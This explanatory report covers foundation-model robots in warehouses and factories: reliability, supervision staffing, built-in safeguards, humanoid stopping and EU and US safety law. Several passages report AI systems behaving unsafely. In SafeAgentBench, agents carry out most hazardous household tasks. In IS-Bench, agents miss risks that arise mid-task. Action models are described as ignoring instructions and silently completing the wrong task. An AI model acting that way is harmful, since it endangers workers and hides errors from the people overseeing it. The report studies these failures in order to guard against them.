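Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023), one of the first vision-language-action models, outputs movements in the same form as words. It divides the range of each movement into 256 steps and chooses one step for each of three directions, three rotations and the gripper. If the hand can move up to five centimetres either way in one command, each step is about 0.4 millimetres. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* lists newer methods that also convert continuous movements into separate units.

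Physical Intelligence's earlier π0 model (2024) generates continuous movements directly. It starts from random numbers and refines them in ten rounds into a smooth sequence of 50 movements, which lasts about a second on the company's faster robots. The robot carries out the first 25, takes new pictures and plans again. A hand moving at one metre a second travels half a metre in the half-second between pictures. Conventional control software turns the planned positions into motor commands.

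A bigger model may interpret a scene better, but it usually takes longer to respond. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) describes a fairly small *world action model*, which predicts both how the scene will change and what the robot should do. It has 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and runs up to 3.95 times as fast as the previous best open model. The company writes that delay and size still limit the use of the strongest reasoning models in robots.

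Foundation models can already control a robot arm when speed doesn't matter. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes. After five rounds, it had painted a very good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. A slow model is good enough for painting, but an arm that works near people has to react quickly when someone reaches in front of it.

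A programmed arm needs none of this. An engineer guides it through a series of positions, and the arm repeats the path to within a fraction of a millimetre. A sensor checks whether the part is in place, and if it isn't, the arm stops and reports a fault. The engineer can run the path in an empty cell beforehand, measure how far the arm reaches and put the fence outside that distance.

A programmed arm needs the part to be where the program expects it. *F.03 Arrives at BMW*, by the humanoid maker Figure, explains that fixed motions can't reliably pick car parts out of containers and sort them for the assembly line, because carts and bins arrive in slightly different positions and parts may have rotated or be partly hidden. People do this work today, so the realistic alternative to a foundation model is often a person rather than a programmed arm.

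### What changes for the supervisor

At each step, RT-2 controls a robot by outputting seven numbers, each with 256 possible values, which allows about 72 quadrillion possible outputs. Engineers can cap the speed and force of all of them, but they can't test each one in advance.

The set of tasks is also open-ended. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) says that the company's Dream-1 model can control robots it wasn't trained on and perform tasks nobody has demonstrated to it. Generalist, another robotics company, says its GEN-1.5 model can learn a task from as little as 12 seconds of demonstration. With a programmed arm, an engineer had to set up each new task and could also check whether it was safe. A shift leader who can teach a robot a task with a short demonstration may skip that check. A company could allow only tasks from an approved list, which would restore much of the old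 protection but give up some of the flexibility it paid for.

Mistakes also become harder to see. A programmed arm that finds no part usually stops, but a vision-language-action model nearly always produces some movement. The robot may pick up the wrong pair of shoes, place them in the bin and move on to the next order. Someone watching would notice the mistake only if they knew which pair was ordered. A barcode scanner or a scale under the bin would catch many such mistakes without relying on the model's judgement.

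Humanoids may make this worse. Liu and colleagues point out that people attribute understanding and intentions to robots that look and move like humans, even when the robots' abilities don't justify it. A worker might see a humanoid turn its head and assume it has noticed them.

Software updates are another problem, because retraining changes numbers that all of the model's tasks share. A new version that folds cartons better may grip bottles worse, so testing only the task that engineers meant to improve isn't enough. Dream Labs sells access to its model over the internet, so an update it makes could change how a warehouse's robots behave.

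Amazon's FAR-1, which has 62 billion parameters, controls about 500 production robots. If each did 600 tasks an hour, an update that lowered the success rate from 99.9% to 99% would cause an extra 2,700 failures an hour across the fleet. If Amazon first tried the update on ten robots, their failures would rise from about six an hour to about 60, and staff would notice quickly. But if the update also caused a dangerous movement once in every million tasks, ten robots running around the clock would take about a week, on average, to produce one.

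### Trials and production in late 2026

FAR-1 is in production, but it runs on only 500 robots, about one in 2,000 of Amazon's fleet. Neither the size of the model nor the number of robots using it shows how often people help them.

Amazon's new version of Proteus, a mobile robot, takes conversational instructions. Scott Dresser of Amazon Robotics said that a worker tells it what needs doing and "it figures out the priority, the route, the timing". It can work across the warehouse floor, while the current version, which moves carts of up to nearly 400 kilograms at 25 US sites, works only in dock areas, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026). The new version is not yet in use and is due in Europe in the first half of 2027.

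Amazon designed the original Proteus to move among employees without a fence, so it already worked close to people. The main change is that the new version could misunderstand what someone wants. If a worker says "clear the dock" and means the empty carts, the robot could drive safely but take away the full ones, causing an hour's work. Having the robot repeat the job back before it starts would help, and would take a few seconds of human time per instruction.

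Agility Robotics probably has the longest commercial record with humanoids. At a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO, its Digit robot lifts plastic crates from mobile robots onto conveyors. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) reports that the deployment began as a pilot in late 2023 and became a multi-year commercial agreement in June 2024. Digit has moved more than 100,000 crates there, and Agility reports 65,000 operating hours across all its robots. Neither figure shows how often a person had to restart a robot or pick up a crate.

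People at these sites work apart from Digit. In *Built for the Real World*, Agility Robotics says that every humanoid it has deployed works behind physical barriers, because the ability to intervene was not enough to guarantee people's safety. This statement, from a company that sells the robots, supports the safety engineers' view that a supervisor is a poor main defence.

Agility unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) describes it as a robot for work close to people, while Agility says it shares their space "at a safe distance" without barriers. That would not be enough for a worker to take crates directly from the robot's hands. The launch came about a year after the commenter on Brooks's essay called 24 months a conservative estimate for leaving the cell, but it does not establish a record of work outside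 the cell.

In a trial at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, two Figure 02 robots placed sheet-metal parts on a fixture, where a conventional industrial robot welded them, according to Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025). Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that they loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours. Figure set three targets: a cycle of 84 seconds, more than 99% of cycles with all three parts placed correctly, and no interventions in a shift. It counted an intervention whenever a person had to pause or reset the robot.

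Figure did not publish how well the robots met those targets, as Assembly Magazine points out, and did not mention remote driving in its account of the trial. The published totals allow a rough check. At three parts a cycle, 90,000 parts are 30,000 cycles, or 24 for every hour of running, whereas a robot that kept up the 84-second cycle would complete about 43. The robots may have spent much of the time waiting for the line, so the gap doesn't prove that they were slow or needed help.

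Figure's targets are also consistent only if the robot can correct its own mistakes. A ten-hour shift at 24 cycles an hour has 240 cycles, so a robot could misplace parts in two of them and still meet the 99% target. Someone or something would then have to reposition those parts. If a person did this once a shift and took two minutes, the robot would need only 12 seconds of supervision per machine-hour. But a pause on an assembly line can hold up everything after it, so the car maker has a reason to want no human interventions at all.

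Figure 03 came to the plant in June 2026, according to 虎嗅网. It uses Helix 02, Figure's vision-language-action model, to sort parts into a trolley and pull the trolley away. Figure calls this a first demonstration. In *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, Torka writes that the Figure 02 trial showed humanoids can work safely under real production conditions. Torka also quotes Figure's chief executive on the new robot's soft components and the touch sensors in its hands. BMW's statement gives no injury or intervention numbers to support the safety claim.

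Other factories have chosen simpler bodies or narrower jobs. 虎嗅网 reports that the Chinese battery maker CATL makes battery packs with the help of the Galbot S1, a wheeled robot that can lift 50 kilograms and run for eight hours. UBTech's humanoid Walker S1 could do only part of the work at a workstation, so people did the rest. It also needed an hour of charging after about three hours of heavy work. Its successor can bend to the floor and change its own battery. These changes remove two reasons for a person to step in, but they don't have much to do with the AI model.

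Tesla's humanoids are further from production. According to *Are Humanoid Robots Really Ready*, Elon Musk has acknowledged that the Optimus robots in Tesla's factories are still there for research and data collection. People may drive robots remotely in such work to record training examples, so the number of robots on a factory floor is a poor measure of how many could work alone.

### How reliable the models are

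In September 2026 Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes that were new to the model. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version of the model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour.

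The improvement is large, but 56% is far too low for a robot to work without help. The robot is more reliable at each step than the score suggests, because a long task gives it many chances to fail. If a task had ten equally hard steps and the robot could not recover from a mistake, a 56% success rate would mean that it got each step right about 94% of the time, up from about 79% for the older version. Homes also vary much more than packing stations, so Helix might do better in a warehouse.

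*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such models cope with small changes to LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated handling tasks. It varied seven things, including the camera angle, the lighting, the layout of the objects and the robot's starting position. Models that succeeded in about 95% of the standard tasks fell below 30% under modest changes. They were most sensitive to the camera angle and the starting position.

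Changing the wording of the instructions made little difference because the models tended to ignore them completely. A model that ignores instructions can still score well if each scene in the test has only one usual task. In a warehouse, it would carry out the familiar task smoothly whatever the worker had asked for. Newer models may be less fragile, but a high score on a standard test is weak evidence that a robot will work after someone bumps its camera.

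Simulations remain common because they are cheap and repeatable. FLUX 3 Action, for example, leads the RoboLab-120 ranking, and NVIDIA describes RoboLab as a high-fidelity simulation benchmark. Factories need much more than a leading benchmark score. A speaker in Boston Dynamics' *Trends in Robotics* said that robots on today's factory lines are 99.7% reliable, and that reaching that level is the one problem without a good solution yet.

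Showing that a robot has reached a given level of reliability takes many trials. A robot that succeeds 100 times in a row could still have a failure rate of about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 tasks requires about 3,000 successes in a row. That takes five hours at 600 tasks an hour, but 125 hours at the BMW trial's pace of 24 an hour. Engineers would have to repeat the trials after a major update.

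### How many robots one person can cover

Small differences in success rate matter a great deal for staffing. Suppose a robot attempts 600 tasks an hour, each failure takes two minutes of a person's time, and the person can safely be busy half the time. The staffing formula then gives these results:

| Success rate | Failures per hour | Human minutes per machine-hour | Robots per person |
|---|---|---|---|
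| 99% | 6 | 12 | 2.5 |
| 99.7% | 1.8 | 3.6 | about 8 |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 25 |
| 99.99% | 0.06 | 0.12 | 250 |

Going from 99% to 99.9% removes nine failures out of ten and lets one person cover ten times as many robots. It also cuts the cost of supervision. Dream Labs charges from $3 an hour to run its model. If a supervisor costs $30 an hour, the 12 minutes of help at 99% cost $6, twice the model's starting price. At 99.9%, the help costs 60 cents.

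The number of supervisors needed depends as much on the pace of work as on the success rate. At 24 cycles an hour, as in the BMW trial, a robot that succeeds 99% of the time would fail about once every four hours, and one person could cover about 60 robots.

Companies could also reduce the two minutes. A remote assistant may need only ten seconds to point at the right shoe, while someone who has to walk across the building may need ten minutes. Amazon is developing Project Eluna, which Greenawalt describes as an agentic AI model, to help its warehouse operators make decisions. If similar software also helped people diagnose stopped robots, each person could supervise more robots even if the robots themselves didn't improve.

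Like the formula, the table leaves out failures that nobody notices. If half of the failures at 99.9% went unnoticed, one person would appear able to cover 50 robots instead of 25. Those 50 robots would make 15 uncorrected mistakes an hour, such as putting the wrong shoes in a customer's parcel.

### Why task success doesn't measure danger

A success rate records whether the shoes ended up in the bin, but not whether the arm passed a few centimetres from someone's face on the way. A robot could succeed in 99.9% of tasks and still be dangerous if it moves fast near people. One that works inside a fence may never hurt anyone, even if it drops every twentieth item.

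How a robot moves can matter as much as where it ends up. Liu and colleagues trained a control model for a humanoid on human demonstrations and compared its simulated movements with Fitts' law, which describes how people take longer to reach smaller or more distant targets. They argue that the usual measures of task completion don't capture principles like this. A person working beside a robot may expect its hand to slow down near a small target, and could reach in at the wrong moment if it doesn't.

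Some tasks are dangerous even when a robot does them correctly. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents 750 household tasks in a simulator, many of them hazardous to people or property. Even the most cautious agent refused only 10% of the hazardous tasks when the instructions were detailed. A robot that is told to heat a sealed can is more dangerous if it is better at the task.

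Other tasks are safe only if the robot takes precautions along the way. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in 161 simulated household scenarios containing 388 risks, checking whether they dealt with each risk at the right point in the task. The agents had little awareness of risks that arose as they worked. Prompting them to think about safety helped, but often made them complete fewer tasks. A company that chose its robots by success rate alone could therefore end up with the less careful ones.

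Both experiments tested models that are now well over a year old, and current ones probably recognise more hazards. They also tested planning in a simulator rather than a robot's physical movements. A robot whose model rules out swinging a knife near a person can still do so if it doesn't detect the person.

Operating hours are a better basis than success rates for judging danger, but companies need a lot of them. If Agility's robots had injured nobody in 65,000 hours, that would rule out, at 95% confidence, only injury rates above about one per 22,000 hours, or 11 years of full-time work. As with fenced factory robots, hours behind barriers are weak evidence of the risk to someone standing next to the robot.

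### Turning interventions into training data

Robot makers expect today's interventions to reduce the number needed later. Like Motional with its cars, they can train the model on recordings of each failure and of how a remote operator corrected it. *Human Intervention Powers Humanoid Autonomy*, by the investment research firm Sacra, predicts that a small pool of operators will come to supervise many robots, and that the companies that turn interventions into better behaviour fastest will win.

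The makers also have a strong financial reason to make this work, because with remote driving alone, every additional robot needs almost another full-time person. Sankaet Pathak, chief executive of the humanoid company Foundation, says of companies that plan to rely on remote driving, "I just don't see them scaling to large fleets". Sacra's *Shared Autonomy Over Teleoperation* describes the alternative, in which the robot does most of the task and a person takes over only in unusual cases.

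Large fleets have an advantage because engineers can collect examples of rare failures faster. A failure that happens once in 100,000 tasks would occur about once a week on one robot working around the clock at 600 tasks an hour. Among 500 such robots, it would occur about three times an hour, so engineers could collect hundreds of examples within a week.

There is good experimental evidence that learning from corrections works. Luo, Xu, Wu and Levine (2024) had people correct robot arms while the arms learned precise tasks, such as inserting a memory card into a circuit board. After one to two and a half hours of physical training, the arms succeeded nearly every time, and people had to intervene less as the arms improved. On average, the arms succeeded about twice as often as ones that only imitated human demonstrations. But each arm learned one task at one workstation, which is much easier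 than working across many sites.

Physical Intelligence tested a similar method on longer jobs in *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025). The company trained a model on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections from people who took over remotely when the robot made mistakes. The robots folded laundry, assembled boxes and made espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled how much work the robots completed in a given time and roughly halved their failure rate. Because the method combined several kinds of data, the result doesn't show how much the corrections alone contributed.

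To get from 99% to 99.9% success, a company would have to halve the failure rate more than three times. The early gains may be the easiest, since common failures produce the most training data.

There is much less evidence from workplaces. Figure redesigned the wrist electronics of Figure 03 after the forearm failed more often than any other hardware at BMW, so interventions can improve a robot's body as well as its model. But the company hasn't shown that the new forearm fails less often. Sacra describes Figure, Agility, Foundation and their competitor Apptronik as still early in collecting real-world data. Figure's jump from 9% to 56% in unfamiliar homes shows that more data can help a lot, but those data recorded human behaviour, not interventions.

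Corrections can also teach a model the wrong thing. If a tired operator puts an item in the wrong bin and the company trains on that recording, the mistake can spread to every robot that runs the model. A robot that narrowly misses a worker's hand but completes its task may not trigger an intervention, so the near miss won't reach the training data unless someone reports it or a sensor records it.

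## Safeguards built into the machine, and the rules that require them

A fence or a force limit protects workers even when no one is watching the robot or its model has learned the task poorly. Engineers designed these safeguards for machines that repeat known motions and stay safely still without power. A robot with a foundation model may do something new every hour, and one that walks on two legs can fall when its power goes off, so the safeguards provide only some of the same protection around these robots.

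### How safeguards work without a supervisor

A fence keeps people out of the robot's reach. Workers sometimes need to get in, so the gate usually has an *interlock*, a switch that stops the robot when the gate opens. Where materials have to pass in and out, a light curtain can replace the gate. It sends a row of light beams across the opening and stops the robot when something breaks one. A pressure-sensitive mat or a laser scanner can stop the robot when someone enters an area of floor. The Texas Department of Insurance (2025), whose workers' compensation division advises employers, recommends combining barriers and sensors with rules, training and protective equipment.

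Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, divide a built-in safeguard into detection, evaluation and reaction. They work at Siemens and use one of the company's reference designs as an example. In that design, an emergency stop button sends a signal, a safety-rated controller evaluates it, and two heavy switches called contactors cut the power to the motors. If one sticks, the other can still cut the power.

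Siemens calculates that this whole chain fails dangerously 7.35 times per billion hours, or once in about 136 million hours. Nobody could confirm that rate by running robots, because 95% confidence would require about 400 million hours without such a failure, over 6,000 times the operating hours that Agility reports for all its robots. Engineers instead calculate the rate from how often each part fails, how many faults the system detects by itself, and whether one cause could disable both switches. The method suits contactors, which are simple parts with known failure rates.

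Some safeguards still need a person after they stop the robot. A light curtain detects someone crossing it but not someone already inside, so a worker has to check that the area is empty before resetting the robot. A scanner that covers the whole area can let the robot continue by itself once everyone has left.

Force limits allow a robot to touch people, as long as it doesn't hit or press them too hard. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the limits distinguish between contact that traps part of the body against something and contact that strikes a part that is free to move away. The robot standard ISO 10218-2 lists force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body. The list is advisory, but since 2025 the standard has required companies to measure the forces and pressures. Rounded edges and soft surfaces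 help a robot stay within the limits. Hartmann and colleagues expect that for faster work, companies will often do better to keep people at a distance.

*Speed and separation monitoring* does this without a fence. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes robot cells in which a laser scanner monitors a protective field around the robot and a wider warning field around that. The robot works at full speed while both fields are empty. It slows steadily as someone approaches through the warning field, reaching half speed halfway through, and stops (a protective stop) when the person reaches the protective field.

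### How far away a person has to be

The protective field has to be large enough for the robot to stop before anyone reaches it. The formula for its size first appeared in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, in 2016. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 moved the formulas to Annex L, which is a binding part of the standard. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the 2016 version:

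S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person moves before the robot has stopped. S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and S_s is how far it moves while braking. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches into the field before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, it assumes 1.6 metres a second, a brisk walk. With a reaction time T_r, a stopping time T_s and a robot speed v_r, the first two terms are

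S_h = 1.6 × (T_r + T_s) and S_r = v_r × T_r

Suppose the robot moves at 1.5 metres a second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then needs another 0.4 seconds and 0.3 metres to stop, and that C, Z_d and Z_r add up to 0.2 metres. The table compares this automatic stop with one that depends on a supervisor who takes one second longer to react.

| Part of the distance | Automatic stop | One second slower |
|---|---|---|
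| The person walks | 0.80 m | 2.40 m |
| The robot moves before braking | 0.15 m | 1.65 m |
| The robot brakes | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Margin | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Total | 1.45 m | 4.55 m |

The extra second adds 3.1 metres, because the person and the robot both keep moving towards each other. Increasing the radius from 1.45 to 4.55 metres makes the circle around the robot almost ten times as large, at 65 square metres. Few factories could keep that much space empty around every robot. One second is a good reaction time even for someone who is already watching. If a supervisor took 13 seconds, the average in Coventry University's driving simulator, the distance would grow by about 40 metres.

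Automatic devices should therefore prevent collisions, and companies shouldn't count a supervisor's reaction as part of the protection. Slowing the robot down also does more to prevent collisions than adding supervisors. At 0.25 metres a second, with equally hard braking, the robot in the example would stop well under a tenth of a second after it began to brake, and the total distance would fall to about half a metre.

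The formula's drawback is that it assumes everyone nearby might be walking straight at the robot. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) argue that assuming a constant walking speed causes unnecessary stops. They add data on how people speed up and slow down, which lets the robot predict the smallest distance that would remain if it had to stop.

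Himmelsbach and colleagues addressed a different kind of needless stop. Ordinary sensors can't distinguish a person from a delivery robot, so an arm stops for both. The researchers used thermal cameras to detect people up to four metres away, which would let the arm keep a shorter distance from other machines. But clothing, masks and helmets hide body heat, so the system could mistake a well-covered worker for a machine and stop the arm too late.

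Needless stops increase the staff needed when someone has to reset the robot each time. If a robot stops six times an hour and each stop takes up 30 seconds of a person's time, that adds up to three minutes an hour. Someone who can safely be busy half the time can cover at most ten such robots, even if the robots never fail at a task.

### Limiting a model from outside

A safety controller compares the robot's speed, position and distance from people with fixed limits, and slows or stops the robot when a movement would break one of them. These checks don't depend on how the model that chooses the robot's movements works. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 describes several such safety functions, including monitored speed and monitored standstill, in which the motors stay powered but any movement triggers a stop.

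These functions work only if the model can't change the limits, so the safety controller needs its own settings and its own processor, or at least a well-isolated part of one. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition requires protection against hackers and against unauthorised changes to these settings, including a checksum, a short code used to detect changes. If the safety controller is separate, engineers can update the model without proving again that the speed limit works.

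The controller limits how the robot moves, but not what it does with an object. A robot can stay within its force limit and still hand someone a hot pan. If it holds a knife, the blade may press on a hundredth of the area that a padded gripper would, so the same force produces a hundred times the pressure. The standard's pressure limits cover this if engineers test the robot with that knife, but a robot that picks up whatever its model selects may hold an object nobody tested it with.

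In the introduction to its standard, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) avoids the term "collaborative robot" because companies can validate only an application as collaborative, not a robot by itself. An application includes the robot, its task program and the objects it handles, so the whole job has to be made safe. ISO contrasts a small, harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large, harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues.

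Foundation models make this approach much harder to follow, because the application may change several times a day, and validating it for tissues doesn't cover bolts. A company can solve much of this without improving the model. It can keep hot and sharp objects out of the robot's reach, use a gripper that can't hold them, or have a separate temperature sensor stop the arm. It can also validate the application for a limited range of objects and have software reject the rest, but that protection depends on how well the robot recognises what it is holding.

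### Why a walking robot can't simply switch off

When a fixed robot arm loses power, its brakes hold it still. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its software keeps correcting its balance, so cutting the power makes it fall, possibly onto the person the shutdown was meant to protect. Ding and colleagues call this the *fail-passive gap*. The safe state for such a robot is standing still under active control, which requires working motors, sensors and software.

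To find out which part of the safety system engineers can't yet certify, researchers built a small cell around a Unitree G1 humanoid that carried cubes between two workstations. A light curtain guarded the open side. When something broke a beam, a safety-rated controller sent a stop command by radio to software on the robot, which told the balancing program to halt the robot and keep it standing. Established methods can assess the system up to the point where the command leaves the controller. After that, stopping the robot depends on a computer without a safety rating and on the manufacturer's balancing software, whose failure rate is unknown.

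The robot needed 0.3 to 1 second to stop, and Ding and colleagues put the worst case for the whole chain at about 1.1 seconds. That total includes the longest radio delay they measured, 39 milliseconds. But the system allows up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the connection as lost, so the true worst case is nearly 1.3 seconds. A person walks about two metres in that time, compared with 0.8 metres in the fixed-arm example. The humanoid may also be walking towards the person, which would close the gap between them further.

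A faster stop isn't always safer. With both feet on the ground, the robot can slow down quickly, but in the middle of a step it has to put its foot down first. If it brakes too hard, it may lose its balance and fall.

Ding and colleagues also cut the robot's connection in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds every time. That is encouraging, but with only 12 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 22%, at 95% confidence.

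*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for predicting whether a stop would succeed. The researchers start simulations from recorded states of a real robot, such as a moment halfway through a step. In each simulation, a backup program tries to bring the robot to a stable pose with both feet on the ground. A neural network learns from the results to estimate the chance of success from the robot's current state. Most states are easy to stop from, so the researchers concentrate on the borderline ones, where the network makes the most mistakes.

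On a working robot, the network can trigger the stop automatically when its estimate falls below a chosen threshold, ideally before the robot reaches a state it can't stop from. Raising the threshold reduces the risk of stopping too late but causes more needless stops. The researchers limited the method to a known task in a known environment. A robot that takes on new tasks will reach states not covered by the network's training, so the method is weakest for the robots that foundation models make possible. Ding and colleagues, several of whom also worked on this study, add that a learned estimate doesn't provide the failure rate that certification requires.

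One simpler solution is a wide wheeled base, which lets a robot switch off safely. Another is a fence, which still protects people from a humanoid if it is strong enough and stands further away than the robot can fall. Both give up some of the benefit of a robot with legs, which is that it can walk through spaces built for people.

### The draft standard for balancing robots

Existing standards don't cover robots that balance actively. According to a proposal submitted to ISO for a new standard, the one for driverless industrial trucks excludes them. ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot moving around, and the standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites.

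The new standard, ISO 25785-1, was a working draft in June 2025, according to the catalogue of the Institute for Standardization of Serbia (2025). By June 2026 it had become a committee draft, which national experts were reviewing. It still has to go through further drafts and votes, so a company that installs a humanoid now can't rely on a finished international standard for the robot's balance.

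According to ISO, the draft covers any industrial robot that needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, including four-legged robots and balancing robots on wheels. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, which rules out shops and homes. A second part, which the committee will develop separately, will cover how companies integrate these robots into a particular job. Because the danger depends heavily on what the robot carries, the second part may matter as much as the first.

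The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by a person, including by remote control. The standard would therefore cover a humanoid that walks by itself but not the same robot steered all day by a remote operator. Remote control doesn't make a robot less likely to fall, so companies that begin with it and automate later should plan for the standard from the start.

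### Nvidia's Halos and Agility's Digit

NVIDIA, the chip company, sells Halos, a safety system for robots. The company's IGX Thor computer runs large AI models on one part of the chip and safety functions on another, the "safety island", which has its own power, clock and connections. If the AI part crashes, the safety island should still be able to stop the robot. NVIDIA rates the island as capable of SIL 3, the second-highest of four levels of reliability for safety functions. "Capable" means a complete system could reach this level if its builder gets everything else right.

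Halos can also use AI to decide when a safeguard should apply. In NVIDIA's example, a driverless forklift loads a trailer. Its sensors keep mistaking the trailer's walls and cargo for obstacles, so it slows to a crawl or stops. Cameras in the building monitor the loading area, and if they detect nobody there, the system suspends the forklift's own safeguards. The system switches them back on if someone enters the area, steam covers a camera, or a light fails.

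This could save a lot of time, but a missed person becomes much more dangerous. Suppose someone enters the loading area once per hour while the safeguards are muted, and the cameras miss one person in 100,000. The cameras would then fail dangerously once every 100,000 muted hours, over 1,000 times as often as Siemens's emergency-stop chain. Most of those failures wouldn't injure anyone, since the forklift might be far away, but the example shows how accurate the cameras have to be. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, has inspected the safety concept, a step that comes before certifying a working installation.

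Agility is building IGX Thor and Halos into the system that Digit uses to detect people. NVIDIA's inspection laboratory is checking Digit's safety software, AI components and protection against hackers before an outside agency decides on final certification. NVIDIA therefore inspects how customers use its products, although an accreditation body oversees the laboratory. NVIDIA also reports more than 30 certificates and assessment reports, but it obtained them for driverless cars. They are good evidence for parts of the computer and its software, but provide little evidence about whether Digit stays upright.

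### What EU law requires from January 2027

The EU's new Machinery Regulation replaces the existing directive on 20 January 2027 (AIPlusInfo, *Introduction to Robot Safety Standards*). Manufacturers must assess a machine's risks before they sell it, including risks from software updates they already plan. Following technical standards is voluntary under the text published by the Council of the EU (2023), but a machine that meets the officially recognised ones is presumed to comply with the regulation. Otherwise, the manufacturer must show compliance another way.

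The Regulation lets manufacturers use emergency stop buttons only as a backup to other safeguards, so a humanoid's maker couldn't leave out a scanner just because a supervisor has a stop button. Where jams are likely, the manufacturer must provide a safe way to clear them. A machine may restart automatically only if this creates no danger. The driverless forklift at the water-bottling company evidently didn't meet that condition.

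Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" can change how they act through machine learning. Their control systems must keep them within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machines at all times. Neither the machine nor its operators may change the limits of a safety function if this could cause danger, even while the machine is learning. If software performs the safety function in these machines, the manufacturer must make it possible to record data on its safety decisions and keep the data for a year.

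The movement space of a fenced robot is easy to define, but a "defined task" is harder to specify for a robot that can switch from folding towels to sorting car parts. If the manufacturer defines the task as "handling goods", the definition excludes almost nothing. A definition that lists the permitted objects and places protects people better but, like an approved list of tasks, makes the robot less flexible.

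Manufacturers can carry out the conformity assessment themselves for most machines. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that an outside body must assess, including safety components that have fully or partly self-evolving behaviour and use machine learning to perform a safety function. Whether this rule applies therefore depends more on what the AI does than on how large or capable it is. A foundation model that chooses which shoes to pick up doesn't trigger the rule if an ordinary scanner protects people, but a camera system that uses machine learning to decide when the robot must stop could.

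It is less clear how the Regulation treats a network that learned during training but no longer changes, such as a fixed version of the one Sun and colleagues trained. The Regulation's introduction exempts software that cannot learn and only carries out programmed functions. A fixed network can no longer learn, but nobody programmed its decisions line by line. Manufacturers would be wise to ask an assessment body about this early.

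The Regulation also creates a problem for two-legged robots. After a normal stop, a machine has to cut the power to its motors, though it may keep it on for operational reasons if it monitors the stop. That exception could cover a humanoid that stands still and balances. But the Regulation requires that machines be stable enough not to fall and that a power failure not create danger. A manufacturer might meet these requirements with a robot that sits down before its battery runs out, but the robot would have no time to sit down after a sudden electrical fault.

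The EU will add more detailed rules for AI in machines later. In July 2026 it published a law that changes its AI Act. KAN, a German commission on workplace safety and standards, explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that requirements for high-risk AI in machines will now appear only in the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* by EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks. EUROGIP expects the change to spare manufacturers a second assessment under the AI Act. But manufacturers may have to design robots without knowing the final AI requirements for more than a year and a half after January 2027.

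### What US workplace law requires

The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, has no specific standards for the robotics industry, according to its web page *Robotics*. Employers must instead follow rules for machines in general, which require them to guard dangerous moving parts and lock out a machine's energy before maintenance. For a humanoid, lockout means making it sit, lie down or hang from a support before anyone cuts its power.

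Where no specific rule fits, OSHA can use the General Duty Clause. It requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm, according to the trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety (2018). An OSHA presentation lists a citation under the clause after a robot completed an automatic cycle and pinned a worker against a guardrail. Manufacturers and standards committees now describe falling as a hazard of two-legged robots, so an employer would struggle to argue that the hazard was unrecognised.

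OSHA also has a technical manual chapter to help its inspectors evaluate industrial robots. *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots*, by the law firm Orr & Reno, reports that OSHA updated the guidance with NIOSH and a robotics industry association. The robot references on OSHA's hazards page are this chapter, dated September 2021, and a 1984 NIOSH publication about a worker whom a robot pinned against a steel post during maintenance. OSHA's main robotics page lists no guidance specific to humanoids.

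That page does list private standards, but states that they aren't OSHA regulations. The main American standard is based on the 2011 edition of ISO 10218, so it lacks the 2025 edition's detailed rules on collaborative work. The page separately lists the older specification that contains the separation formula, though. AIPlusInfo expected an updated American version in 2026. It also notes that courts and regulators treat such standards as a benchmark, so an employer who ignores these voluntary standards takes a legal risk.

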